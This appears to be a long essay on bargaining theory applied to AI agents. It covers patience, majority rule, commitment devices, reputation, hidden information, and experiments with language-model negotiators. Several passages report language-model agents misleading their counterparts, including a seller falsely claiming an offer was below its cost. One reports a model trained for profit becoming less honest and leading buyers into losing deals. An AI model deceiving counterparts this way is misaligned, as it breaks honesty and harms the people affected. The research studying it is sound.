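Suppose that A, B and C take turns to propose, their discount factor is 0.6, and all three expect A to get 20 hours, B 30 and C 50. A asks for 40 instead, and offers B 25 and C 35. B refuses, because everyone now expects B to get all 100 hours in the next round, which is worth 60 hours to B today. Any proposer who asks for more than expected must leave at least one of the others with less than 50 hours, and that agent will refuse if it expects the same 60-hour reward. Anyone who later tried to keep some of B's 100 hours would be refused for the same reason.

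Binmore and colleagues note that only one split remains if every agent behaves the same way in each round, whatever has happened before. With three agents, the shares are then in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², in the order in which the agents propose. With δ = 0.9, the first gets 37 hours, the second 33 and the third 30. Binmore and colleagues are wary of this assumption in two-party bargaining because it also fixes what agents believe. Suppose an opponent is expected to offer an even split but demands 60% every time. The other agent must still expect an even split in the next offer. The assumption is more plausible for a simple program that responds only to the latest offer than for an agent that keeps a record of the talks.

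### Majority rule

Patience can become a disadvantage when a proposal needs only a majority. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of majority bargaining in 1989, with legislatures in mind. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise the members lose a round, and a proposer is again chosen at random.

With three members, a proposer needs only one other vote, so it makes an offer to whichever member will accept less. A member accepts if the offer at least matches the value of what it expects to get by refusing. If all three have a discount factor of 0.9, a member who refuses expects a third of the 100 hours on average, which the delay makes worth only 30 hours now. The proposer therefore offers one member 30 hours, keeps 70, and gives the third member nothing.

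Now suppose A has a discount factor of 0.95, and B and C have 0.8. If each still expected a third of the hours, A would need at least 32 hours to vote for a proposal, and B or C would need 27. B and C would therefore choose each other and leave A out. But if A were never chosen, it would expect less from the next round and would accept less than they would. If members behave the same way in every round, all three end up with the same minimum, about 28 hours. B and C each choose A about 30% of the time. On average, A gets 30 hours, while B and C get 35 each.

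If every member had to agree, A would average 67 hours and B and C only 17 each, again assuming that members behave the same way in every round. Because A is patient, the others must offer it more hours to get its vote, which helps A when they need that vote and hurts A when they can reach agreement without it. The designer of a system in which several agents share resources could therefore change which objective prevails by changing the number of votes required, without altering any agent's patience or fallback.

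*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games in which up to ten language-model agents divided items, negotiated treaties or set budgets. The experiments varied the agents' capability, their number and how strongly their interests conflicted. Testing the prediction about majority rule would require agents that differ in patience to bargain once under majority rule and again under unanimity.

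## Can an agent win by committing to a demand?

So far, A and B could always accept less than they first demanded. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up this freedom. A *commitment* is a step that prevents an agent from later accepting less, or penalises it for doing so. If A can't accept fewer than 90 of the 100 hours, and B knows this, B has to choose between 10 hours and nothing.

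In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer will refuse to pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

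The bet doesn't work if the seller can reach the third party, who collects nothing from a sale at $16,000 and might cancel the bet for a modest sum. Schelling notes that bets with many people would be expensive to cancel. AI agents might instead lock a deposit in software that nobody can override.

Schelling also imagined a culture in which adding "cross my heart" makes any demand absolutely binding. If both parties can do this, whoever speaks first wins. If only one can, that party has the advantage. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then no deal is possible. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage here, because the other can't deter it by committing first.

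These are thought experiments, but in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* Schelling recalls seeing the idea confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### The Nash demand game

In Nash's 1953 demand game, two agents commit to demands at the same time, without seeing each other's. If the demands add up to no more than 100 hours, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

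Every efficient split is an equilibrium of this game, since an agent that asked for more would get nothing. Both agents demanding all 100 hours is also an equilibrium, because neither can get anything by changing only its own demand.

The agents may also choose their demands at random. If each considers only 40 and 60 hours, in one equilibrium each demands 60 a third of the time. The talks then fail one time in nine, when both demand 60, and each agent averages 40 hours, the same as it would get by always demanding 40.

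Subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a single prediction in the alternating-offers game by ruling out threats that an agent wouldn't want to carry out. An agent that has really committed to a threat can't choose whether to carry it out, so the argument no longer applies. Binmore and colleagues accept that commitments would make the split indeterminate again, but like Schelling they doubt that bargainers can often make them. This doubt may be less justified for software agents, because another program might be able to inspect their instructions.

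Nash narrowed the prediction by making the agents slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. Demanding a little more then slightly raises the risk of failure, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution. The rest of this literature mostly relaxes the assumption that demands are binding, and lets agents back down if they accept a penalty.

### Commitments that may not hold

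*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models agents that each make a demand before knowing whether they will be able to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each agent privately learns its own cost of conceding and then decides whether to hold firm. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a simplified version in which each agent has a probability q of being stuck with its demand, because conceding would cost it more than the whole surplus. Otherwise conceding is free. If both agents concede, they meet halfway between their demands.

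With q = 20%, an even split is not stable. Suppose both agents plan to ask for 50 hours, but A asks for 66. If B is free to concede, it does, because it expects about 40.4 hours from conceding and at most 40 from holding firm. A averages almost 56 hours, including the times when both are stuck.

B has the same temptation. In one equilibrium, both ask for 60. The talks fail when both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time, so each agent gets 48 hours on average. Both would prefer that they each ask for 50, but neither can trust the other to do so.

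Dutta proves that whenever q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. For any q, there is also an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability q², which is 81% when q is 90%.

The result depends on what the agents learn about each other's costs. If the costs can take any value in a range and both agents learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to concede, many of the failures disappear. When both face the same uncertain cost, the talks never fail. A greedier demand leaves the other agent with less to gain by conceding, so the greedier agent backs down.

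Dutta contrasts this with a model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, in which a commitment succeeds with a fixed probability, however large the demand, so both parties demand everything. A penalty for conceding should therefore encourage more moderate demands than a commitment that holds or fails at random.

### What backing down costs

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a later paper by the same economist, extends the bargaining over multiple rounds. In each round, both parties announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each party can hold firm or accept the other's offer. A party that accepts incurs a penalty of k for each unit by which it falls short of its own demand. If both hold firm, they make new demands in the next round, with no penalty for lowering them.

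Under these rules, A can't get all 100 hours. Suppose A demands all of them and B asks for one. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and its penalty is 1 hour per hour conceded, conceding is worth 98 hours to A, while holding firm is worth at most 90. B would get nothing by conceding, so it holds firm. An extreme demand therefore gives the other side more reason to hold firm.

Dutta then considers bargainers who would never stay in an equilibrium when another would be better for both. They agree at once, and as the penalties become very large only one split remains:

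A's hours / B's hours = (k₁ / k₂) × (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁),

where k₁ and k₂ are the penalties for A and B. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 and equal penalties, A gets 75 hours and B gets 25. This is close to the alternating-offers result of 73 to 81 hours for A, although neither agent now has an advantage from proposing first. If B's penalty is three times A's, the split becomes 50 to 50. If A's principal then triples A's penalty too, it returns to 75 to 25.

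Raising both penalties in proportion makes the outcome more predictable. For two equally patient agents with penalties of 1, any split that gives A between 33 and 67 hours is possible. With penalties of 10, the range is 48 to 52 hours.

The formula above applies when payoffs equal hours. More generally, the right-hand side sets the ratio of the agents' utilities, so the agent with more at stake can get less. In an example that Dutta takes from Ehud Kalai, two people divide 100 chips, which are worth $3 each to the first and $1 each to the second. If they are equally patient and face equal penalties, the first gets 25 chips and the second gets 75, worth $75 to each. Nash's solution would divide the chips evenly. The same penalty deters the first person less because each chip is worth more to them, so a principal with high stakes would need to set a larger penalty to get the same share.

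### A reputation for obstinacy

An agent may not need a commitment device if its opponent suspects that it can't compromise. Even a small chance that a bargainer is obstinate can matter a lot, because a flexible bargainer can imitate an obstinate one (Wolitzky 2024, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, MIT lecture slides). Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published the standard model in 2000.

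Suppose A's discount rate is 1% per day and B's is 4%, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, which means it always demands 60 hours and never accepts less. A flexible agent also starts by demanding 60 hours, but it would accept 40 if it had to. Each flexible agent then only has to decide when to give in, so the talks become a *war of attrition*.

A loses 0.4 hours, or 1% of 40, by waiting another day to accept 40 hours. If B gives in first, A gains 20 hours. A is therefore willing to keep waiting if B has a 2% chance of giving in each day. B loses 1.6 hours per day by waiting, so A must have an 8% chance of giving in each day for B to keep waiting.

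The more patient agent gives in faster, which seems odd. Wolitzky describes a similar paradox in the ordinary war of attrition, where the player who values the prize less wins more often. This result reverses when players might be obstinate. Since a flexible A would probably have given in early, each day that A holds out is strong evidence that it is obstinate. At these rates, B would be certain that A is obstinate after about 37 days, while A would need about 150 days to be certain about B.

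But those two dates can't differ in equilibrium, because a flexible B has no reason to keep waiting once it is certain that A is obstinate. B must therefore sometimes give in at the very start, which makes a B that holds out more likely to be obstinate. If B gives in immediately with a probability of 89%, a B that doesn't give in has a 47% chance of being obstinate, and each agent would become certain on day 37 that the other is obstinate. A expects about 58 hours and a flexible B expects 40.

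The table shows how the result changes with B's reputation, keeping A's chance of obstinacy at 5%.

| Chance that B is obstinate | Agent that may give in at once | Probability that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | B | 89% |
| 20% | B | 58% |
| 47% | Neither | – |
| 70% | A | 79% |

B therefore needs about a 47% chance of being obstinate to make up for being four times as impatient.

As obstinacy becomes rarer on both sides, patience matters more. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of being obstinate, B gives in immediately more than 99% of the time. The agents may choose which obstinate demand to imitate. If A asks for 80 hours, its reputation for obstinacy grows faster than B's whenever B asks for more than 20. If A asks for 90, B can ask for 50 and build its reputation faster. Abreu and Gul proved that as obstinacy becomes very rare, and agents can imitate many different demands, the split approaches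 the one set by relative patience, here 80 to 20, and the order of offers stops mattering.

The model therefore supports the patience formula when agents are almost certainly flexible, but a well-founded reputation for obstinacy can override it. Real disputes look less like wars of attrition than these models suggest. Wolitzky notes that studies of union contracts find more compromises than predicted, and that one side rarely gives in completely.

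### Sending a tougher delegate

A principal can also commit by choosing who bargains. According to Schelling, it can give the agent instructions that are hard to change or choose an agent with incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Suppose both principals have a discount rate of 4% per day. Agents with that same rate would split the hours evenly, but if A's principal sends an agent that discounts at 1%, A gets 80 hours. A principal could try to do this with a language-model agent by writing a lower discount rate into its instructions. We can call the patience set by these instructions *prompted patience*. It may differ from the patience implied by the principal's own discount rate.

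This works only if B can observe A's instructions. Otherwise, B's strategy can't depend on them. Against any fixed strategy, A's principal does best with an agent that acts on the principal's real preferences, since a more patient agent would sometimes refuse deals that the principal would rather accept. Schelling likewise calls a commitment that the other side can't see a needless loss of flexibility.

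B also has to believe that the instructions will last. A principal can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so showing it to B once proves little. The principal might need to register the prompt with a third party that would tell B about any change.

If B's principal also sends an agent that discounts at 1%, the split returns to 50-50. Either principal could then gain by choosing an even lower rate. If both continue until their agents don't discount at all, the formula no longer predicts a split.

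Two tough delegates can also leave both principals worse off. If two equally patient agents both demand 60 hours and are equally likely to be obstinate, neither gives in at the start, and a flexible agent expects only 40 hours. Raising both chances of obstinacy from 5% to 20% doesn't change that expectation, but it raises the chance that both agents are obstinate and never agree from 0.25% to 4%. Delay may also hurt the principals more than their agents. After 37 days, any deal has lost 78% of its value to a principal that discounts at 4% per day, but only 31% to an agent that discounts at 1%.

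### Commitments written as programs

AI agents might be able to make more complicated commitments than people can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how two such agents might bargain. Each commits to a *program*, a procedure whose demands can depend on the other agent's program. For example, A's program might demand all 100 hours if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than 50 hours and fight if B demands more than 50.

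Much of the contest takes place before the bargaining, while the agents are still choosing their programs. An agent can commit to part of a program now and leave the rest until later, for example by handing its decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way. It can also think, develop better ways to commit, or open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Closing a channel is a version of Schelling's unreachable party and has the same risk, since both agents may do it. This phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then exchange demands and specify what each agent will do if they fail to agree.

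Agents that can write conditional programs may still make incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to lower its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible. But this promise would give the other AI a reason to demand more, so both may prefer an unconditional commitment.

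B could also read A's program before choosing its own. A can prepare for this by writing a program that demands 50 hours if B hasn't read it and 70 if B has. B then gets 30 hours for certain if it reads the program, and either 50 or nothing if it demands 50 without reading it. The second option is better on average if B thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A's program will accept an even split, so B may choose not to read it.

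For this reason, DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which would require each agent to predict the other's program correctly. A second post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, argues that agents can have good reason to commit before they know enough to predict each other correctly. An agent's past behaviour may not help much with prediction, because its earlier bargains may have had lower stakes and its reasoning may have changed since. The post recommends studying what each agent might believe about the other and what it would do as a result.

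This is a good argument that capable agents can fail to agree, but it doesn't show how often they would. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions might predict each other much better than two unrelated systems would. Purchasing agents that make thousands of similar deals also have plenty of relevant experience. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation because only two agents interact at a time. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. The argument is therefore strongest for rare, high-stakes bargains between unfamiliar agents.

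### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that such agents can sometimes limit their losses without agreeing on what is fair. The paper studies programs that can read each other's code. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with.

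In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

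To avoid this, each assistant can keep its aggressive program as a default and add a *renegotiation* step. If the two defaults would clash, each program lists the other outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome on both lists is better for both assistants. If the lists don't overlap, the defaults apply.

The first assistant can safely add slot 3 to its list when the two assistants would otherwise fail to agree. Slot 3 is worth 1 to the second principal, the same as slot 1, so the second assistant gains nothing by rejecting slot 1 to get slot 3. If the first assistant also listed slot 2, the second would have a reason to reject slot 1 to get slot 2. The first assistant's list must also depend on the other program's list, because otherwise the shared rule might choose slot 3 when the first assistant could have had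 slot 1.

If both assistants reason this way, each principal gets at least 1. More generally, each party gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad failure would be. When A and B divide 100 hours, A's least preferred efficient split gives everything to B, so A is guaranteed only 0 hours, which is no better than an ordinary failure to agree. But if failure would lead the agents to disrupt each other's work, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 hours, the guarantee would raise both from −20 to 0. It can prevent a destructive conflict, but it doesn't help either agent get a larger share.

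The result also requires several conditions:

- Each party knows the other's payoffs, and each program can read the other's code exactly.
- The parties choose their programs independently.
- They use the same rule for picking from the overlap, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for both never makes either worse off under that rule.
- When extending its list doesn't change its expected payoff, a party extends it.
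- Each party is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for extending its list in this way.

The last condition may not hold. Once the first assistant has listed slot 3, the second risks less by shortening its own list, so it might do that, hoping for a better result. The first assistant could respond by listing slot 3 only if the second doesn't shorten its list, but the published proof doesn't cover this version. In its agenda, the Center includes these assumptions about beliefs among those it would like to relax or understand better. It also asks whether agents would demand more in the first place if they expected renegotiation to make a failure less harmful.

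DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the minimum can't be raised in general, because for some beliefs that satisfy the conditions, the parties would not choose programs that guarantee them more than this.

### Predicting a winner

Commitment theory can predict a winner only if something distinguishes the agents before the talks begin. For example, only one agent might be able to bind itself, or one might lose much more by backing down. Outsiders often can't observe such differences. Schelling complained that the usual claims about bargaining strength are true only if being strong just means winning. Explaining a good result afterwards by saying that the winner was more committed is circular in the same way.

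If two agents are equally able to commit and neither sees the other's choice in time, the theory predicts no advantage for either. It predicts a range of possible splits and some risk of no deal. This risk is the main difference from the basic alternating-offers model, in which fully informed agents settle immediately.

Two agents can fail to reach a deal even if each follows a rule its developer considers fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that independently developed AI systems might follow different rules for choosing among agreements. One might insist on the agreement with the largest total payoff and another on the most equal one.

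## What changes when agents hide their patience or their alternatives?

The formulas for patience and outside options assume that each agent knows the other's. If B can hide its patience or outside options, the split also depends on what A believes about them, and B has a reason to mislead A.

### Claims and delay

Suppose A discounts at 1% per day but doesn't know whether B discounts at 1% or 4%. If offers came quickly and A knew B's rate, B would get 50 of the 100 hours at 1% and 20 at 4%. If B says it is patient, A learns nothing, because an impatient B could say so just as easily and would gain 30 hours if A believed it. For the same reason, A learns nothing if B says that another provider has offered it 60 hours.

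Waiting is better evidence because an impatient agent loses more by it. Suppose A offers 20 hours and B holds out for 23 days to get 50. An impatient B would rather accept the first offer, because 50 hours after that delay are worth slightly less to it than 20 now. A patient B values them at about 40. If B waits this long, A can therefore believe that B is patient, but the two agents have lost about a fifth of the surplus to the delay. Strikes and long lawsuits may have the same explanation. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere write in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000) that bargainers may need costly disputes to show credibly how strong they are.

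Delay can also reveal a good alternative. An agent's *reservation price* is the most it would pay as a buyer, or the least it would accept as a seller. Suppose one buyer's reservation price is $60 because it can get the same computing time elsewhere for that amount, while another's is $100 for the same reason. If holding out would cut the price from $50 to $40, the first buyer's gain would double from $10 to $20, while the second's would rise only from $50 to $60. The first buyer would wait even if it lost almost half of the $20 to delay, but the second would not wait if it would lose more than a sixth of the $60.

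### An opponent of unknown patience

Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, adds uncertainty about patience to the alternating-offers game. Player 2 is one of two types, one more patient than the other, and player 1 knows only how likely each type is. Rubinstein restricts how player 1 may interpret unexpected offers and proves that the outcome is then typically unique and depends on player 1's initial belief.

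Suppose A proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.9, while B's is either 0.9 or 0.7. If A knew which, it would get 53 hours from a patient B and 81 from an impatient one. If A doesn't know, it can safely offer B 47 hours, which either type would accept, or make a lower offer that only an impatient B would accept. The safe offer is better for A if the chance that B is impatient is below about 49%. An impatient B then gets 47 hours instead of the 19 it would get if A knew its type, while a patient B gets 47 either way.

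Now suppose that chance is 80%. A demands a share x, which an impatient B accepts. A patient B refuses and makes a counter-offer that leaves A a share y. Two conditions determine the offers:

1 − x = 0.7 · (1 − y)

y = 0.9 · 0.8x + 0.9² · 0.2y

The first condition makes an impatient B indifferent between accepting A's demand and copying the patient B's counter-offer. The second makes A indifferent between accepting the counter-offer and starting again with its original belief. The solution is x = 0.75 and y = 0.65. An impatient B therefore gets 25 hours immediately, and a patient B gets 35 hours one round later, which is worth 32 hours now. A patient B can't ask for the 47 hours it would get if A knew its type, because an impatient B would make the same demand.

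An impatient B gains from keeping its type secret in both cases. A patient B loses 15 hours' worth from the secrecy in the second case and nothing in the first. A also loses from not knowing B's type, averaging 72 hours' worth in the second case instead of the 75 it would get if it knew.

These exact figures depend on the restrictions on beliefs. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) recall that early models with private information had a vast number of equilibria, even when only one side had it. Hidden patience also need not cause any waste. Ausubel and colleagues point out that if the parties know each other's valuations and are unsure only about discount factors, they can trade immediately at a price between those valuations. A and B could likewise follow a rule that always splits the hours evenly.

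### When a deal may not be worth making

Hidden alternatives cause a more serious problem, because the parties may not know whether any deal would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied all possible *mechanisms*, meaning sets of rules that turn the parties' offers or reports into an outcome. They assumed that each party's valuation is independent of the other's and can lie anywhere in a range. If the ranges overlap, so that gains from trade are possible but not certain, no voluntary mechanism can ensure that the parties trade exactly when both could gain without a subsidy from an outsider.

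Suppose a seller's and a buyer's reservation prices are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the item more, their combined gain would average $16.67. One way to get honest reports is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported price and the seller receive the buyer's. If the seller's price is $40 and the buyer's is $60, each gains the full $20 difference, so neither can do better by lying. But the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so someone else has to supply the missing $20.

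Ausubel and colleagues show that any efficient mechanism with honest reports must give each party the same expected payoff as this one, apart from a fixed fee. No fee is possible in this example because a seller with a reservation price of $100 and a buyer with a reservation price of $0 both expect to gain nothing from trade, so they would refuse to pay. The outsider would therefore have to contribute $16.67 per negotiation on average.

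Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows a trade only when the gain exceeds $25, and it captures 84% of the possible gains. The parties can achieve this by naming prices simultaneously and trading at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the best equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its reservation price plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its own plus $8.33. With reservation prices of $40 and $60, the seller asks $51.67, the buyer bids $48.33, and they miss a gain of $20. Neither side benefits from the secrecy on average. Each gains an average of $7.03, compared with $8.33 if they traded whenever there was a gain to be made and split the gains evenly.

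The same figures apply to A and B if each has a secret outside option worth anything from 0 to 100 hours. If neither option could be worth more than 50, an even split would always be acceptable to both and the theorem wouldn't apply.

This mechanism also requires the parties to walk away from gains they can see. In 7 out of 32 negotiations, their offers reveal a gain of less than $25. If they can't commit to stopping there, they will want to keep talking. In a model without such commitment, from a 1984 paper also titled *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, trade often comes only after costly delay.

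More traders reduce the inefficiency. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result that with m buyers and m sellers, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m². The theorem also assumes that money has a constant value to each party. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough.

### A seller who can't stop cutting the price

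If only the buyer has a secret, the seller may earn less when it can revise its price. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller, while the buyer values it at $100 with a probability of 70% and at $60 otherwise. If the seller could make only one final offer, it would ask $100 and earn $70 on average.

But if the buyer refused, the seller would infer that the buyer values the item at $60, and would then want to cut the price to $60. A buyer who values the item at $100 can foresee this. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round to gain $40 is worth $36 now, so this buyer won't pay more than $64 in the first round. The table shows the average results, using the same discount factor for both parties.

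| Seller's position | First price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer | $100 | $70 | $0 | $18 |
| New offer each round, discount factor 0.9 | $64 | $61 | $25.20 | $1.80 |
| New offer each round, discount factor 0.99 | $60.40 | $60.10 | $27.70 | $0.20 |

As rounds get shorter, the first price approaches $60, the lowest value the buyer could place on the item. This is an example of the *Coase conjecture*. The informed buyer gains and the seller loses, but the total surplus rises because a buyer with the lower value also gets the item. A selling agent that can change its price every second is therefore in a weaker position than one that can't, so its principal might want to limit how often it can revise an offer.

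*One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, describes a similar result for two early models, one of them Rubinstein's. When offers are frequent, the uninformed party does as badly as if it were certain to face the strongest possible opponent, and the parties settle almost immediately. In the patience example, however, this holds only if A thinks B is likely enough to be patient. If A discounts at 1% per day and B at either 1% or 4%, A must think there is at least a 60% chance that B is patient.

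Real negotiations show some of this pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which sellers' offers fell over time, buyers' offers rose, and more patient buyers paid less.

### Proof instead of signals

AI agents might be able to prove some facts directly. B could show A a signed offer from another provider, or have a third party certify the instructions that set its discount rate. In the example with an 80% chance of impatience, a patient B would prove its patience immediately, because it would get 47 hours now instead of 35 a round later. A would then know that a B that offers no proof is impatient, and would offer it only 19 hours instead of 25. Proof removes the delay and raises A's average from 72 to 75 hours.

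With more types, disclosure spreads from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that B's position, if A knew it, would get B 20, 30, 40 or 50 hours, with equal probability. If A gives a silent B the average of 35 hours, the two strongest types do better by proving their positions. Silence then means that B's position is worth 20 or 30 hours, so A offers 25, and the type worth 30 discloses too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer its position as well. Economists call this *unravelling*. B still gets 35 hours on average, so in this example disclosure shifts hours from weak types to strong ones without changing the total or A's average share.

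Unravelling doesn't start if the strongest type already gets as much as it would by proving its position. If A thinks B is probably patient and offers 47 hours to either type, a patient B gains nothing by proving its patience, and an impatient B can hide its impatience. Unravelling may also stop early if some agents can't prove their position. Suppose B's position is worth 20 or 50 hours with equal probability, and half of all agents can't prove theirs. A silent B then has the weaker position two times out of three, so its position is worth 30 hours on average.

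It may also be hard for B to prove its principal's patience. Certified instructions show only the patience B was prompted to have, and the principal could still change them. The instructions may also reveal too much. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs to know the upper limit, but a seller who saw that limit would know how much more it could demand.

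### How language models use private information

In theory, private information should often help the agent that has it, but Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen found the opposite in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). They had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask. The researchers drew reservation prices from ranges that guaranteed gains from trade. They told both agents, one agent or neither agent the other's exact reservation price, and ran 80 trials per condition with each of five models.

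The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition, so secrecy barely affected the total surplus. It did affect the split, and the side that knew less got the larger share. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both prices, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them.

The uninformed agents' opening offers help explain this. In about two thirds of trials, an uninformed agent opened with a price that its opponent could not profitably accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both agents had full information. Uninformed agents therefore acted somewhat as if they had committed to a tough demand. The informed agents opened more gently and conceded more than they did under full information. The experiment always paired a model with itself, so a different informed opponent might have used its knowledge better.

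The informed agents also misled their opponents without gaining from it. An AI judge rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), and they averaged 1.0 to 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 on credulity, slightly above the neutral score of 2. A second judge ranked the experiments' honesty in nearly the same order, though its scores differed.

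When one side believes the other's false claim, both can lose a deal. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, a seller with a cost of 22.4 said an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, concluded the cost was probably above 25. It raised its offer only to 26, the seller refused, and neither gained anything.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit. Training the seller against an unchanged buyer moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. The seller also became less honest, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 to 28 percentage points. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. The seller therefore gained partly because the buyer accepted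 deals that a rational buyer would refuse.

Bergemann and colleagues studied the harder case in which neither agent knows whether a deal is possible. Both reservation prices were secret, and a third of the items offered no gains from trade. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 items in every buyer-seller pairing, for 15,000 negotiations.

When a deal could benefit both sides, tougher bargaining did not always lead to fewer deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then conceded quickly. It got 77% of the surplus in its completed deals and closed 96% of its negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, got 24% of the surplus and closed 86%. The agents faced the same uncertainty, so the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved can't explain all of the gains they missed.

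Training produced a tradeoff between a model's share and its deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share as a seller rose from 33% to 61%, but its deal rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The 14B model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised the 14B model's deal rate to 99%, but its share returned almost exactly to its starting level of about 40%. The reward for profit was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model learned to close deals instead of holding out for good ones.

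### When more information reduces the total

Revealing everyone's values might allow useful trades that secrecy would prevent. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, changing what the prompts revealed while keeping the markets and rules the same. The experimenters supplied true information, so agents didn't have to decide whether to disclose it or prove it.

One test was a *double auction* with three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one unit. Each agent submitted one price without seeing the others'. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, and so on, until a bid fell below its matching ask. Agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs under coarse disclosure, and the exact numbers under full disclosure.

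Full disclosure reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 94% to 92%. The submitted prices still ranked the traders well enough that over 99% of the gains would have been captured if every profitable pair had traded. But sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so many bids fell below the matching asks. Because the traders knew the exact values, each pair faced something like Nash's demand game, in which two players who each reasonably try to claim a large share can both end up with nothing.

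In a smaller test with four models, sellers got a smaller share when only buyers were given exact values, and a larger share when only sellers were. Theory would suggest this direction, but *Used Car Salesbots?* found the opposite.

In bargaining between one buyer and one seller, it also mattered who made the offer. In games with one offer and one reply, some runs told only the seller both sides' values, while others told both sides only whether a profitable deal existed. The seller's extra information raised its average gain for all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten. Knowing an opponent's limit is most useful to an agent that can base a final offer on it.

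Full disclosure could also lead to more deals but less equal ones. When Grok 4.7 agents could exchange up to six messages, full disclosure raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But sellers got 99% of the surplus when the seller started and 17% when the buyer did.

Exact information helped more when the agents had to find a good trade as well as divide its gains. In a barter game with two resources, revealing exact values instead of preference rankings lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten resources and many more possible trades, revealing exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

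The information can also go to a mediator instead of the bargainers. In a test with four models, a third agent tried to maximise the total gain and proposed a trade that both bargainers had to accept. With exact values, the mediator achieved nearly the maximum gain, whereas agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings alone. The mediator also had a different objective from the bargainers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from withholding the values from them.

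## Do language-model agents that are told to be patient win more?

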